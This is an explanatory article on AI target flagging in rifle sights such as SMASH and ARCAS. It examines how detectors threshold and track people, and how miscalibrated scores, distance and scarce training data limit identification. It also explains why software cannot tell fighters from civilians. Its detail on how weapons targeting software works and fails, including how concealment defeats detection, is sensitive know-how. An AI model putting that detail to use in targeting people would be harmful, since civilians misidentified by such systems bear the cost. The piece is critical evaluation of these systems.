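# AI Target Flagging in Soldiers' Gunsights and How Far a Shooter Should Trust It

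## What a gunsight that flags people shows the shooter

Some rifle sights now contain a camera and a small computer that search the scene for possible targets and flag them in the shooter's view, usually with a box or an outline. Software that finds or classifies possible targets but leaves the decision to a person is called aided target recognition (AiTR). Israeli infantry carried such sights into Gaza in 2023, and the US armed forces have ordered them repeatedly, mainly for shooting down small drones. The sights can also flag people, and the soldier then has to identify the person before firing.

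Suppose a soldier is watching a street at dusk through one of these sights. A figure comes out of a doorway 150 metres away with something long in one hand, and a rectangle appears around the figure. The rectangle means only that the software has found a pattern in the camera image that resembles the examples its developers trained it on. The figure may be an enemy fighter, a resident carrying a pipe, or a member of the soldier's own platoon who has taken a wrong turn, and the rectangle would look the same in every case.

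### Detection, identification, tracking and fire control

A computerized sight can do several jobs. Detection is finding that an object, such as a person, is present. Identification is determining who or what the object is: friend, enemy or civilian. Tracking is following one chosen object from frame to frame as it or the weapon moves. Fire control is calculating or timing the shot for the tracked object. Manufacturers usually sell tracking and fire control as one unit, called a "fire control system".

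A sight can detect and track a target and time a shot very well without any means of identifying the target. The industry's language makes this easy to miss. Smart Shooter, the Israeli maker of the SMASH sight, writes on its web page *It's not a standard rifle Optic* that SMASH "recognizes the target", and that once the soldier has locked on and pulled the trigger it "will do the rest". Nothing in the maker's or users' descriptions of how the sight works suggests that it can tell an enemy from a bystander, though a reader could take "recognizes" to mean that.

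Trust is also different from reliance. Trust is a soldier's belief that the flags are right, while reliance is how far the soldier's decisions follow them. A soldier who doubts the sight may still fire on its flag because there are two seconds to act and no other information. Another may trust the sight and still check every flag against what the platoon leader said on the radio. A soldier who stops searching a treeline because no box has appeared there is relying on the sight as much as one who shoots at a box.

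Trust is calibrated when it matches the aid's accuracy in the current conditions. A sight might be right nine times out of ten at 50 metres in daylight and far less often at 250 metres in rain, so a soldier who feels equally sure in both places has misjudged it in at least one. Calibration also depends on what the aid is accurate about. A soldier can have good reason to trust that a boxed shape is a person but no reason to take the box as a sign that the person is hostile.

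### SMASH from the shooter's side

SMASH began in 2018 as a heavy device that Israeli troops used to shoot down incendiary kites and balloons. By December 2023, soldiers in Gaza had a version weighing about 700 grams, and the Israeli military (IDF, 2023) published an account of how they use it.

The soldier presses a button at the front of the weapon, and the sight draws a rectangle around every potential target in range. The soldier picks one and releases the button. The sight then follows that object and circles its centre of mass. The computer uses the object's direction and speed and the weapon's ballistics to predict where the bullet and target will meet. The soldier still aims and pulls the trigger, but a mechanism stops the pull from completing until the barrel points where the calculation requires. The soldier can also turn the assistance off and fire normally.

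Wasserbly's (2022) report for the defence publisher Janes, *AUSA 2022*, describes the same sequence, with a box, a selection switch and a shot that the sight releases only when it is aligned to hit. Smart Shooter's brochure, *SMASH 3000*, lists the steps as "aim, suggest, lock, fire", and "suggest" fairly describes what the rectangle does.

In this sequence, only the soldier judges who the target is, and does so when choosing which rectangle to lock. The search separates things that look like targets from things that do not. The lock, the prediction and the held shot would work the same way on an enemy rifleman, a medic or a farmer.

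The IDF's own article is inconsistent about whether the sight can tell enemies from friendly troops. According to its opening summary, the sight identifies "the enemy within seconds". But at the end, Major Yoav, who heads the infantry and commando department in the military's weapons development administration, lists features still to come, including an option for soldiers to identify their own troops through the sight to avoid friendly fire. In December 2023, then, the sight put rectangles on potential targets but could not yet mark which of them were Israeli soldiers. Smart Shooter's brochure for the SMASH 3000 doesn't list such a function either.

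Scott Thompson, who runs the company's US operations, has given a more careful description. *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (Schogol, 2026) quotes him as saying that tracking starts "once the user identifies the target (independently or using the detection system guidance)". The soldier is still responsible for identifying the target but may use the flag to do so, and the difficulty in judging these sights is determining how much the flag can help.

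The performance figures given for SMASH measure how often shooters hit their targets. Major Yoav says the sight quadruples a soldier's chance of hitting a moving target with the first shot. Smart Shooter's brochure has a chart of "sample test results" in which both trainees and experienced shooters, standing without support, hit moving targets at 100 metres with 80% of first rounds. The chart doesn't give the number of shots or shooters. The company calls the figure a "hit rate", which can be confusing because in the study of detection a hit rate is the share of real targets that the software flags or that a person calls targets. The company's figure doesn't measure how often soldiers choose the right target.

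Better aim also makes a soldier who mistakes a civilian for a fighter more likely to hit that civilian. If ten soldiers each make this mistake and fire once, with a 20% chance of hitting, they will hit two of the ten civilians on average. If the sight raises the chance to 80%, they will hit eight. Smart Shooter advertises SMASH as "keeping friendly forces safe and reducing collateral damage". That claim is plausible for people near a correctly chosen target, since fewer bullets go astray, but not for people the soldier has wrongly targeted.

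Distance makes the choice harder. The brochure gives a range of up to 300 metres against ground targets in daylight, and 100 metres against small drones, through optics with no magnification. At 300 metres, a person 1.8 metres tall looks about as high as a mark of less than 4 millimetres on a page held 60 centimetres from the eye. A soldier can see a figure that size and may make out how it moves, but clothing, insignia and anything in the person's hands are much harder to make out. Smart Shooter also sells a version with a four-power scope, the SMASH X4, and says it extends detection, recognition and identification "for the shooter". That phrase is accurate, because magnification helps the soldier identify the target.

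### ARCAS and the Army's goggles

The Israeli defence company Elbit Systems promises more for its Assault Rifle Combat Application System (ARCAS), an add-on that sends the picture from a thermal or daylight camera to a small display at the soldier's eye. Its brochure, *ARCAS* (2021), lists automatic target recognition, motion detection and "friend or foe identification" as features but does not explain how any of them works.

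Elbit Systems' product page, *Assault Rifle Combat Application System*, lists a range of 580 metres for detecting a human target, 250 for recognition and 120 for identification. What these ranges tell a soldier depends on how Elbit defines the terms. According to a company spokeswoman cited in Popular Science's *This high-tech gunsight could allow soldiers to shoot around corners, Matrix-style*, detection means distinguishing the target from its surroundings, recognition means telling a person from a car, and identification means making out details such as "armed/unarmed". She said the distances depend mainly on the size of the target in relation to the sensor.

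So the 120-metre figure describes how much detail reaches the sensor, not how often software or a soldier interprets it correctly. A shooter also needs to know more than "identification" in this sense provides, since an armed figure may be an enemy, an ally, a policeman or a householder with a shotgun. The same article gives the effective range of the M4 carbine, which Elbit shows fitted with ARCAS, as 1,640 feet, or 500 metres. Between 120 and 500 metres, the rifle can reach people whose weapons, by Elbit's figures, the sensor cannot show clearly.

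Elbit's promotional video instead shows enemies lighting up in bright red as the soldier comes within range. Unlike a plain rectangle, the red colour identifies a person as an enemy. An evaluator would want to know what information the sight used to make that identification.

The US Army planned to put target recognition in goggles instead of a rifle sight. In November 2018 Microsoft won a $480 million contract for the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset that lays tactical data over the soldier's view. That month, Breaking Defense's *AI In Your Eye* described how Brigadier General Christopher Donahue, who had until recently led the Army's infantry modernisation team, expected target recognition to work. Software trained on thousands of images would pick out a Russian air-defence vehicle or a T-90 tank and alert a missile battery or the squad member carrying an anti-tank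 missile, and a human would decide whether to shoot.

Every example he gave was a vehicle. A model of tank narrows down which army it belongs to, so recognising the type helps with identification, although opposing armies can own the same model. A human body gives no such clue, so software that recognises "person" with perfect accuracy still does not distinguish fighters from residents.

The Army has since replaced the original IVAS with Soldier Borne Mission Command, and in 2025 it selected two contractors for the new programme, Anduril and the start-up Rivet. According to *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026), Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes by October 2026, and its initial goal was to give infantrymen information for targeting and navigation. That information could be a map marker or a range reading as easily as a flag on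 a person, so the article does not confirm that soldiers have received the recognition Donahue described.

### Why a transponder cannot fill the gap

A different technique identifies friendly soldiers. The shooter's equipment sends a coded signal, and a friendly soldier's transponder, a small answering device, sends back a coded reply. The shooter then sees or hears a "friend" indication. If no reply comes, the system returns "unknown".

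A system that looks for a device carried by friendly soldiers cannot identify enemies, because they don't carry one. Someone who gives no reply could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose device has a flat battery, an outdated code or a wall in the way. Popular Science made the same point about the "friend and foe identification" in ARCAS, noting that friends are easy to pick out if their uniforms carry something the sensor can detect, but that foes are not easy to pick out unless they also give off a known signature.

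| Person in view | Image-based flag | Transponder result |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighter | Box | Unknown |
| Civilian | Box | Unknown |
| Friend, device working | Box | Friend |
| Friend, device failed or missing | Box | Unknown |

The table describes a detector and transponder that both work as intended. Together, they let a soldier identify friendly troops whose transponders respond. Enemies and civilians still get the same box and the same "unknown" label, as does any friend whose device has failed, and a soldier in a hurry can easily read "unknown" as "enemy". A transponder also carries a risk because, as Popular Science noted, a capable opponent might use a system that reveals friendly troops to find them.

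### Orders, solicitations and tests in 2026

Most of the US money spent on SMASH in 2026 went on defence against drones. In March a Pentagon counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, bought 210 of the SMASH 2000LE model. The $6.1 million that press reports gave as the price also covered a second counter-drone system, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract*. (A UAS, or unmanned aerial system, is a drone.) In May the Army placed an order worth about $10.7 million. In June the Marine Corps placed a $3.4 million order, with options that could raise it to about $5.8 million, according to the company's announcement in sUAS News, *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract for SMASH 2000LE* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Smart Shooter wins $5.8 million contract with US Marine Corps* mentioned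 a further $1.8 million from the Navy.

On 30 September, Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026) reported a framework agreement with the same task force worth up to $150 million over 36 months. The agreement sets terms for future orders but does not commit the Pentagon to any specific purchase. Smart Shooter says the US military already uses thousands of its sights. UA.News' *Israeli defense company Smart Shooter receives $1.1 million NATO contract* reported that an unnamed European NATO member ordered $1.1 million worth of sights for use against small drones, in a deal announced on 30 November.

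Officials and the manufacturer describe these purchases differently. An Army spokesperson confirmed to Schogol that the sights belong to the service's layered defence against small drones, in which soldiers with rifles deal with whatever gets past the larger weapons. In its release on the same order, published in EDR Magazine as *Smart Shooter receives follow-on U.S. Army award for SMASH 2000LE* (2026), the company says that the sight lets operators engage "aerial and ground targets". These descriptions can both be true, since Smart Shooter's brochure for the SMASH 3000 describes a quick switch between aerial and ground modes. A unit that receives a sight for use against drones may therefore find that it can also be used against ground targets. A good record against drones would be poor evidence about flags on people, because a drone appears against the sky and usually has to be told apart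 only from birds, while a person on the ground appears among other people, most of whom may be civilians.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, did include people in a solicitation with proposals due on 15 May 2026. Part One of *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement* requested AiTR for remote weapon stations, which are gun mounts that an operator controls from inside a vehicle. Drones were the main focus, with "a secondary focus on other threats like vehicular and man-sized targets". The software was to help the operator separate threats from non-threats while keeping false positives low, and the DIU required a human in the loop. "Man-sized" describes an object's dimensions, and the solicitation does not explain how software would establish that an object of that size is a threat.

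Part Three extends the project to small arms. Military Times reported that this would add AiTR to the weapons of troops on foot, and called it the most noteworthy phase. But the DIU's text for Part Three concerns drones, refers to "manually selected" targets, and mentions neither AiTR nor people. Part Three may scale down technology from Part Two, which carries over the criteria of Part One. Software that recognizes people could reach a rifle that way, but the DIU did not ask for it in May 2026.

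The Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, tested the Army's own AiTR software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' comments to adapt it for drone missions, ExecutiveGov reported. The Army trains the models on images of relevant targets in many environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged ones, and it was planning a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. A soldier who sees a flag on a drone's video feed also has to judge who is inside the box, but usually has more time and a different angle. Results from drone tests would need to be repeated with a rifle sight before anyone applied them to rifle sights.

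### What is known of use against people

The clearest public evidence comes from Gaza, and it is uneven. *Israel deploys new military AI in Gaza war* (2024), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, described the army's use of the sight there as a first and quoted an official who attributed it to the number of drones Hamas flies. The IDF identifies one engagement, in which it says soldiers of the Golani Brigade's 51st Battalion brought down seven explosive-carrying drones within seconds.

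There is good evidence that infantry carried the sight in ground fighting. Israel Defense's *Smash Sights Used by IDF Infantry Units Fighting in Gaza* identified it in the military's own photographs of the 51st Battalion and the Maglan special unit. Who Profits, a research group that campaigns against companies involved in the Israeli occupation, recorded Maglan using it in the Al-Shati neighbourhood in December 2023. The group also cites a November 2023 Facebook post by Smart Shooter that shows soldiers aiming at a building in Gaza, with a caption about "transforming Close Quarter Combat scenarios".

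The claim that the sight worked well against people has weaker support. The Israeli news site Ynet wrote that SMASH had proved particularly effective against Hamas fighters "in face-to-face combat", but the article was based on an interview with Smart Shooter's chief executive. The IDF lists "terrorists" among the threats the sight is meant to counter and says that thousands were in use. It gives no figures for how often a rectangle appeared on a person or how many of those people were fighters.

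## How the software turns an image into a flag

The makers of these sights publish little about how their software decides where to put a box. Smart Shooter credits "advanced image processing", and Thompson told Schogol that SMASH uses "computer vision, AI, and advanced algorithms". Neither description includes the type of detector, the pictures it learned from or its error rate. An evaluator has to infer how the software works from patents, Army research on similar sights and the way ordinary object detectors work.

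Smart Shooter's patent *Firearm, aiming system therefor, method of operating the firearm* (Ehrlich, 2018) describes software that can highlight anything that moves, or anything that "looks like a human or a tank". Ehrlich calls any movement in the view "a good indication of a potential target", and in some versions the software ranks close moving objects above distant moving ones, and both above still objects. The application dates from 2012, and a company may never build the designs it patents, so the patent does not show what SMASH runs today. It does suggest asking the maker whether a box marks something that looks like a person or only something that moved. Software that detects only movement would flag a child running in the street but miss a fighter lying still.

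A US Army prototype called AIMLOCK, which finds targets and also steers the barrel, relied on stored patterns. According to the U.S. Army's *automatic targeting system sets sights on improving hit probability*, it searched the view for "known target profiles" and highlighted them for the shooter to evaluate. Most current detectors instead use a neural network that has learned from labelled pictures what a person looks like. SMASH probably does too, judging by Thompson's mention of AI.

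### From pixels to candidate boxes

A digital image is a grid of numbers, which record brightness or colour in an ordinary camera and radiated heat in a thermal one. The usual network for images, a convolutional neural network, passes small filters over this grid in many layers. Early layers respond to simple things such as edges, and later layers combine those responses into what *Feature Extraction and Classification from Planetary Science Datasets enabled by Machine Learning* (2023) calls "higher-order features", such as faces or bicycles. The network learns from examples, without anyone writing a rule for what a shoulder looks like. People draw labelled boxes around the objects in thousands of pictures, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its own boxes and labels come close to the human ones.

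The network produces a long list of candidate boxes for each new image. Each box has a position, a size, a class such as "person" or "vehicle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A single figure usually gets several overlapping boxes, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and discards the others as duplicates. When two people stand close together or one behind the other, the software may discard one person's box as a duplicate of the other's, and the soldier then sees one flag for two people.

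After merging, the software displays only the boxes whose scores reach a set threshold. Researchers usually test a detector over a range of thresholds, but as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out, anyone who puts it to use must pick one, such as 0.5. For a gunsight, the maker or the military customer probably makes that choice, well before a soldier picks up the rifle.

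### One frame at three thresholds

Suppose the software has three candidates for "person" left in one frame of a street at dusk. It scores a man standing in the open at 0.91, a coat hanging from a balcony at 0.62, and another man, lying behind rubble with only his head and one shoulder showing, at 0.34.

| Candidate | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in the open | 0.91 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
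| Coat on a balcony | 0.62 | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Man behind rubble | 0.34 | Flag | No flag | No flag |

Every column uses the same image and network. At a threshold of 0.3, the sight flags both men and the coat. At 0.6 it flags the coat and the man in the open but misses the man behind the rubble, and at 0.9 it flags only the man in the open. No threshold would flag both men and leave out the coat, because the coat has a higher score than the man behind the rubble. A maker can always reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the sight will then miss more people. An evaluator told only that a sight has few false alarms should therefore ask for its hit rate at the same threshold.

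The scores do not measure danger either. The man in the open has the highest score because he is the easiest to see. He may be the resident with the pipe, and the man behind the rubble may be taking aim.

### Following a box from frame to frame

A camera that takes 30 frames a second gives the network 30 slightly different images, so the scores vary. With a threshold of 0.6, a candidate's flag would blink off and on if its score went from 0.62 to 0.58 and back. Developers can prevent this by requiring several frames in a row to agree. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector for security cameras that uses such a rule and a stricter second threshold to suppress false alarms. Waiting for five frames takes a sixth of a second and removes errors caused by momentary blur or noise. It helps much less when the network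 mistakes a coat for a person, because the coat still looks like a person in the fifth frame. A box that has stayed in place for ten seconds is therefore only a little more likely to be right than one that has stayed for one second.

Tracking links a box in one frame to a box in the next, and software separate from the detector may do it. The camera maker Teledyne FLIR sells a target-recognition package with separate "acquisition and tracking pipelines", according to Vision Systems Design's *Teledyne FLIR OEM Launches Prism Ground ISR Software for Tactical Perception*. If the detector and tracker are separate, the tracker can keep a box on the display after the detector stops finding a person there.

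*Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, a set of slides by Tweedell from the US Army Research Laboratory, presents two ways to steady a box when the detector loses its target. One uses motion sensors to hold the box at the target's last known position in the surroundings. The other holds the box at the target's last position in the camera frame and relies on the soldier to follow the target with the weapon. If a man in the open steps behind a wall, the first method would leave the box on the wall. With the second, the box would move with the rifle and could come to rest on someone else. In both cases the box marks where a person was, and a soldier cannot tell this from the box unless the display changes the box's appearance.

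When somebody comes out from behind a wall, the tracker has to determine whether it is the same person who went behind it. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), a paper on tracking soldiers behind cover, requires the software to give a reappearing soldier the same identity as before. Giving that identity to a different person would be more dangerous for a bystander than failing to recognize the same one. If a fighter goes behind a wall and a resident comes out, the software may assign the fighter's box to the resident, along with the soldier's earlier decision that the person in that box was hostile.

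### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean right nine times in ten

The network's last step converts its result into a score between 0 and 1. The score resembles a probability, but the conversion doesn't guarantee that it matches how often boxes with that score are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors perform on unfamiliar images, calls a detector calibrated when, for example, its predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

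Testers can check this by sorting detections into bands by score and counting how many in each band match a real object. If a sight draws 1,000 boxes with scores close to 0.9 and 900 of them contain a person, the scores in that band are calibrated for that test. The average can still hide a difference that matters to a shooter. Suppose 600 of those boxes were on figures within 100 metres and 576 were right, while the other 400 were on figures farther away and 324 were right. With the same score, a nearby flag was right 96% of the time and a distant one 81%. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) reports that some researchers also sort detections by the size and position of the box to catch such differences.

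*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites findings that many neural-network detectors are miscalibrated even on images like those in their training set. In unfamiliar conditions, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, the scores may be too high for wrong detections or too low for correct ones, and the error can vary with the object's class, size and position in the image. A soldier therefore can't correct the scores by lowering them all by the same amount.

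Developers can adjust scores after training, but the adjustment may work only under the conditions it was made for. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) examined how well the scores of two common detectors predict whether a region of an image is empty. An adjustment for regions of one size reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002, where zero is perfect. On regions of other sizes, the error was about as high as before the adjustment. The box around a person shrinks as the person moves away from the rifle, so a maker who has adjusted the scores at 100 metres should show that they are still reliable at 300.

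A missed person has no score, and ordinary detectors do not calculate the probability that a region is empty, according to the same paper. When no box appears along a treeline, it means only that the software produced no candidate above the threshold, not that it checked the treeline and found it clear.

### What distance removes from the image

If a camera covers 10 degrees in 1,280 pixels, its image spans a strip about 52 metres wide at a distance of 300 metres, so each pixel covers about 4.1 centimetres. A person half a metre wide spans about 12 pixels, and a phone 7 centimetres wide spans fewer than two.

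| Distance | Width covered by one pixel | Person 0.5 m wide | Phone 7 cm wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.7 cm | 73 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 100 m | 1.4 cm | 37 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 150 m | 2.1 cm | 24 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 300 m | 4.1 cm | 12 pixels | under 2 pixels |

Doubling the distance halves a person's height and width in the image, leaving a quarter of the pixels. At 300 metres a standing adult still fills roughly 12 by 44 pixels, which can be enough to show a head, a trunk and moving legs. The phone in the person's hand fills about six pixels, and blur from the lens, the air and the shooter's hands will mix those with the surrounding pixels. The image can therefore give the software good evidence that a person is there but almost none about what the person is holding.

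A rifle held side-on is easier to detect than a phone. At that distance it would make a streak about 20 pixels long but only one or two pixels thick, and a pipe of the same length would look the same. If the person turns and points the rifle at the camera, most of the streak disappears.

Many real systems perform worse than these figures suggest. *BLINDSPOT* (2025), which describes a tool for blurring bystanders' faces, used a modern detector that needs a face of about 20 by 20 pixels. Its camera had a much wider view than the 10-degree camera, so in images 1,280 pixels wide its range was only 10 metres. The 10-degree camera would give a face that many pixels out to about 55 metres, but it would show less of the street. Recognising whose face it is also takes much more than finding it.

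Detection depends on how many pixels the software processes, which may be fewer than the camera records. A rifle sight has little room for a processor or battery, and a small computer can process a reduced image faster. *YOLOatr* (2025), a detector for thermal images, had to fit the limited computing power on board ground vehicles, which can carry far more than a rifle can. If a sight halves the width of its image before detection, the person at 300 metres has 6 pixels instead of 12.

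Kotlarski and Cranny-Evans (2021), in *DSEI 2021*, report that the thermal camera in Elbit's ARCAS has 640 by 480 pixels and a 27-degree field of view. If the 27 degrees run along the longer side, a standing person fills about 1 by 4 pixels at Elbit's detection range of 580 metres, 3 by 10 at its recognition range of 250 metres and 6 by 20 at its identification range of 120 metres. Even at 120 metres, each pixel covers 9 centimetres, which is wider than a rifle barrel. A warm or cold barrel may still change the brightness of the pixels it crosses, but whether the picture shows that a person is armed would depend heavily on how they hold the weapon.

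Human observers face the same limit. US Army night-vision researchers measured it in *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems* (2006), using 12 objects normally held in one hand, ranging from harmless to potentially lethal. They photographed each object from 12 angles, in visible light and two infrared bands, to find how much detail observers need to name it correctly half the time. An evaluator could ask for the same measurement of a sight's software for each object.

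Recent weapon detectors do well on closer views. The surveillance detector with the multi-frame rule found 90.2% of the weapons in 2,191 images not used in training, and 94.3% of the boxes it drew were correct. But about four in five of those images contained a weapon, and the test did not measure performance at rifle range. *Real Time Deep Learning Weapon Detection Techniques for Mitigating Lone Wolf Attacks* (2024), an older comparison, tested ten versions of a detector. They found 78 to 88% of handguns but only 44 to 56% of rifles. A detector could therefore score well on "weapons" overall but poorly on rifles, which matter most for a gunsight.

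### Scenes missing from the training pictures

Tweedell calls current AI for small arms "brittle". He writes that AiTR can fail in scenarios that its training did not include or when adversaries change their appearance or tactics. He attributes much of the problem to a lack of relevant, labelled military images, which are extremely difficult to obtain.

Lance, Larkin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Minimizing data requirements for soldier-interactive AI/ML applications through opportunistic sensing* that the Army can't simply ask soldiers to label what they see, because labelling takes time and attention, and a soldier who is distracted in combat may die. They propose collecting data from tasks that soldiers already perform. Tweedell's group has tried part of this with motion sensors on a rifle, which let software tell with 95% accuracy whether a soldier was raising the weapon, aiming,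 tracking or firing. Software could then save images of whatever the soldier tracked. Because these images would reflect what the soldier chose to aim at, a network trained on them would learn the soldier's mistakes as well as the correct choices unless someone checked them.

The shortage continued into 2026. *Tracking the Unseen* reports that no public military video dataset shows people mostly hidden by other objects (severe occlusion). The project supplemented its own data with web clips and film scenes of actors playing soldiers. Another project, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), had 24 training pictures for each of 15 types of military vehicle.

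Companies may have far more training data. Teledyne FLIR OEM's *Digital Solutions for Mission Execution* claims over 5 million annotated items in 20 classes, with synthetic images for classes that are hard to photograph. A buyer cannot tell from that total how many of the items are people crouching in rubble at 250 metres, and a synthetic image contains only the variations its developers thought to include. The fine distinctions the company advertises for its new ground software are between military vehicles.

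Partial concealment hides some of the features a network has learned to detect. If most of its training pictures show whole, upright people, a head and one shoulder will get a low score, as with the man behind the rubble. Concealment affects weapons more because hands and bodies cover them. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) names concealment and gun-like objects in the background as the main causes of error, and proposes using the person's pose as further evidence. Pose can help show that a half-hidden object is a rifle, but it can also cause errors, since a man carrying a pipe or a camera tripod may hold his arms in much the same way.

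Thermal cameras work in darkness, which makes them attractive for a gunsight, but a detector trained on daylight pictures can't simply be used on thermal images. Faces, printed patterns and the colours of a uniform largely disappear, and a person shows up mainly through a difference in temperature from the background. That difference shrinks when walls and ground are about as warm as skin and clothing. Distance also weakens the signal, according to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026). In *DRPCA-Net*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the faintest targets in this field as "only a handful of pixels" without identifiable texture or shape. A warm spot like that might be a person, a dog or a stove pipe.

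Changes of clothing can affect detection and recognition differently. In the 2026 vehicle study, foliage, netting and special camouflage mainly hid the details that separate one type of vehicle from another, rather than stopping the detector from finding a vehicle. A heavy coat or a blanket over the shoulders may likewise cover the uniform, armband or weapon while leaving the figure recognisable as a person. People may also try to deceive a detector, so a test on subjects who do not try can overstate how well the detector will work against an opponent.

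A soldier can notice some of these conditions, such as smoke, snow or a half-hidden figure, but cannot tell which ones the training pictures covered. The maker can provide this information if a buyer asks for separate results for each condition. *Intelligent squad weapon*, an Army research paper, proposes letting soldiers send corrections back to the software so that it adapts with less training data. Each correction could also change how the detector behaves in other situations, so a unit would need to retest it before relying on earlier experience with the sight.

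### Why "enemy" cannot be learned from pictures alone

A labeller can mark a training picture "person" or, if the image is clear enough, "person with rifle". Another labeller who sees only that picture would usually agree, and a network can learn the pattern they both recognised.

The label "enemy" is different because it depends on facts that aren't in the image. Two photographs might show men of the same build, in the same kind of jacket, with the same kind of rifle, at the same street corner. One man belongs to the force that attacked the platoon that morning, and the other to a local militia guarding the street at the platoon's request. To label them correctly, somebody would need to know which group each man belongs to and what that group has agreed with the platoon.

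A developer could still collect pictures of known enemies, label them "enemy" and train a network on them. The network would learn whatever the pictures had in common, which might be a headscarf, a type of weapon or the colour of the local walls. It could score well on test pictures from the same collection. But if it had learned to recognise the headscarf, it would flag residents of another town who wore one and miss fighters who did not.

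Uniforms help where an opposing army wears them and the camera can resolve them, but they don't distinguish soldiers who are wounded or surrendering from those still fighting. Conduct can help more, since firing at the platoon is strong evidence of hostility. Software might learn to recognise a shooter's posture or muzzle flash, but it would also have to establish whom he is firing at, which may depend on something outside the camera's narrow view.

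Whether a person is hostile can also change while their appearance stays the same. Under the law of armed conflict, civilians lose their protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities (*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). A farmer who carries ammunition to a firing position in the morning and walks home in the afternoon may look identical in images taken at those two times.

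Software can mark a person as hostile if it gets that information from another source. Ehrlich's patent describes one way to do this in a hostage rescue. Someone loads pictures of faces in advance and marks each as "friend" or "foe", and the sight's network compares the people in view against them. The network relies on whoever prepared the pictures to judge who is a foe.

Matching also needs far more detail than detecting a person. The US intelligence research programme BRIAR funds work on recognising individuals at 300 metres and beyond. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes one BRIAR system, which combines face, body shape and gait because the image of the face may be too poor to use alone. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) calls identification from aerial footage very challenging even for humans. A correct match gives the shooter a name, which helps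 only if the list it comes from is accurate and up to date.

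## Working out how likely a flagged person is to be an enemy

*The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, an article in The National Interest, reports that the Army's AiTR software correctly identifies up to 98% of pictures of enemy threats, a figure that has circulated since 2021. The article compares this with soldiers' scores when the Army quizzed them with flash cards. Those who could identify close to 70% of the threats pictured often became gunners. It attributes both figures to General John Murray, who then headed Army Futures Command, the Army's modernisation headquarters.

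Even with that number, well under half of flagged people could be enemies on a street where few people are. A commander who hears the number may mistakenly think that 98 out of 100 flagged people are enemies.

### Where the 98% came from

Murray's own forecast was more cautious and conditional. The National Interest's *The Bradley Fighting Vehicle Is Getting a Deadly Upgrade* quoted him, in an interview that first appeared in March 2021, as saying that 98% accuracy "is not unimaginable" if developers train the algorithm properly on the right, uncorrupted data. A month later, in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021), he said that algorithms on experimental platforms could "get to about 98.8 percent accuracy". Osborn (2024), who also wrote both National Interest articles, gave the figure as 99% in August 2024, after Murray had retired. The human score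 also varied, from 70% in one National Interest article to 80% in the other two outlets.

None of these articles names a test, a set of images or a number of trials, and there appears to be no public test report behind the figure. Murray may have been summarising real results, but an outsider can't tell what they measured. The Army was not satisfied with its software at the time. In a solicitation from the previous year, quoted in The National Interest, it asked industry for better detection and false alarm rates in infrared images, and mentioned partly concealed targets and a shortage of relevant data.

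### What the percentage leaves out

The flash cards showed NATO and Warsaw Pact equipment, which is easier to link to an army than a person is. More recent Army experiments also concerned vehicles. In ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, the commander of the 4th Infantry Division describes using AiTR to identify tanks after a week of training the models. A high score on tanks does not show how well a rifle sight would distinguish fighters from residents.

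A detector's accuracy can depend as much on range as on the type of target. *YOLOatr* trained its thermal-image detector on US Army pictures of four kinds of vehicle, taken by day and night at distances from 1 to 2.5 kilometres. On other pictures from the same distances, the detector scored 99.6% on a summary measure where 100% is perfect. At 3 kilometres, a distance not included in its training, it scored 37.7%. It found 44% of the vehicles, and only 51% of its detections were correct. The Army's image collection also includes pedestrians, but *YOLOatr* tested the detector only on vehicles.

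A change of viewing angle also made an experimental Air Force program, which Military Times dates to 2021, less accurate. The program had learned to find a single missile seen at a slant. When its operators gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but its confidence score was 90%, Major General Daniel Simpson said in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. A soldier who saw that score on a display would have had no warning of the errors.

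A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate false alarms from missed enemies. If 4 people out of 200 are enemies, software that never flags anybody will miss all 4 but still be 98% accurate, because it is right about the other 196.

The comparison with soldiers is weak for a different reason. In Breaking Defense, 80% is the score at which the Army considered a young soldier ready for battle, so it was a pass mark, and many gunners presumably did better. Identifying flash cards in a barracks is also a different test from identifying targets in a sensor feed from a moving vehicle. A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same images for the same length of time and compare their hit rates and false alarm rates separately.

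### Why finding more people is different from knowing who they are

Software has advantages in detection because it can search the whole image many times a second without getting tired. Murray recalled that he and his gunner swept their sights back and forth over about 180 degrees, each trying to catch what the other had missed. He expected an algorithm to cover the same ground much faster. According to Lawfare, during a US raid, software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone video, detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

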